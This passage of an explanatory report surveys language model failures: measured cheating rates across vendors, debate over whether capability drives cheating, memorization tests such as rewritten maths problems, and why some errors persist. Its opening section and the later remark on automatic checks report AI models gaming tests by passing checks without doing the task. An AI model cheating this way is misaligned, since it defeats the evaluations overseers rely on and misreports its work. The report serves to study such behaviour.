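Gray Swan also measured how often models cheat, using 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates, so the rate depends strongly on who trained the model. It can also differ widely between models from the same company. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

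TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan considers a cheating rate good enough only if it is very close to 0%. An agent that has 50 opportunities to cheat each day and takes 0.8% of them would cheat about once every two and a half days.

Researchers disagree on whether more capable models cheat more. CyberScoop reported that cheating was unrelated to capability in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, whose researchers attributed it to training methods. But the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models trained more intensively in reasoning cheated more reliably. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, concluded that models increasingly cheat on tests and that more capable ones do so in more sophisticated ways. These findings are compatible if training for reasoning encourages cheating and some developers counteract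 this much better than others.

### Whether models only learned the published examples

Famous failures might disappear simply because developers train models on the published examples. A model trained this way could still make the same kind of error on new examples.

Recent models may answer the "strawberry" question correctly because developers trained them on that question. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* presents signs of this, and small changes to the word still caused errors, which is consistent with such training.

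Memorization cannot explain the progress in arithmetic. A model could have memorized the seven products in *LLM Mental Math*, which are on a public web page, but Mohsenvand's problems were random. The three leading models correctly multiplied all 20 pairs of 20-digit numbers, and there are about 8 × 10³⁹ such pairs, far too many for any training set to cover.

To check whether a model has only memorized the answers to word problems, researchers rewrite the questions. GSM-Symbolic, a test from 2024, changes details such as the numbers in school mathematics problems from a well-known collection. Ni recounts that new numbers alone significantly reduced accuracy at the time, and that irrelevant information lowered some models' accuracy by up to 65%. In Ni's own tests in 2026, GPT-5.4 got 96.8% of the rewritten problems right, and 94.3% when they had an extra clause, which it could not have done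 by only memorizing the original answers.

Other models did worse. Gemini 3 with long reasoning scored 78.2% on the rewritten problems and 56.3% on those with the extra clause. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 75.7% and 85.5%. The version with the extra clause should be harder, so Claude's higher score on it suggests that some of its errors came from the test setup, such as how it wrote its answers. The extra clause is relevant to the problem, so GPT-5.4's score does not show whether irrelevant information still misleads it.

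### What separates these failures from the stubborn ones

One possible explanation is that developers can get rid of a failure when a program can check for it, examples are plentiful, and avoiding it does not make the model worse at other things. The table applies these conditions to the failures covered so far.

| Failure | Can a program check for it? | Are examples plentiful? | What does avoiding it cost? | Where it stands |
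|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic errors | Yes | Yes | More tokens, or a tool | Rare in leading models that reason |
| Miscounted letters | Yes | Yes | More tokens | Less common, but variations still cause errors |
| Invented packages | Yes, with a registry | Yes | Little, if a program checks the names | Less common in larger open models |
| Invented facts | Only if the fact is on record | Not for rare facts | Fewer questions answered | Rate varies widely |
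| Shortcuts | Only once someone has found them | Often not | Lower average accuracy | Persist |
| Adversarial examples | Yes | Yes | Lower accuracy on ordinary images | Persist |

The explanation fits most of these cases. Adversarial examples show why cost matters, since they meet the other two conditions and still persist.

Cheating fits the pattern less well, because automatic checking can cause it. A model rewarded in training for passing a check may learn to pass it without doing the task. A second check can catch this only if the model cannot cheat on that one too.

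Multiplication without written steps is the clearest exception. A program can produce unlimited problems and check every answer, yet UChicago News' *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* reports that models with 2 to 12 layers correctly multiplied two four-digit numbers less than 1% of the time, no matter how long their standard training lasted. The later digits depend on results from earlier steps, which these models had not learned to store and retrieve.

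Developers may not train this ability into large models because doing so can weaken other abilities. When Mohsenvand trained a small model to do arithmetic, an early version scored 16.4 percentage points lower on a test of following instructions. Using a calculator avoids that loss. But the risk of weakening other abilities cannot explain why models fail to learn multiplication when they are being trained to do it.

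The explanation therefore also requires that the model be able to carry out the necessary steps. Writing them out can make this possible, as it did for GPT-5's multiplication. In Sinha's running totals, reasoning before each answer also stopped earlier errors from causing new ones. However, *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 could not tell whether the parentheses in a short string were balanced, even with reasoning turned on. That task is easy to check, examples are unlimited, and counting the parentheses one by one takes only a few steps.
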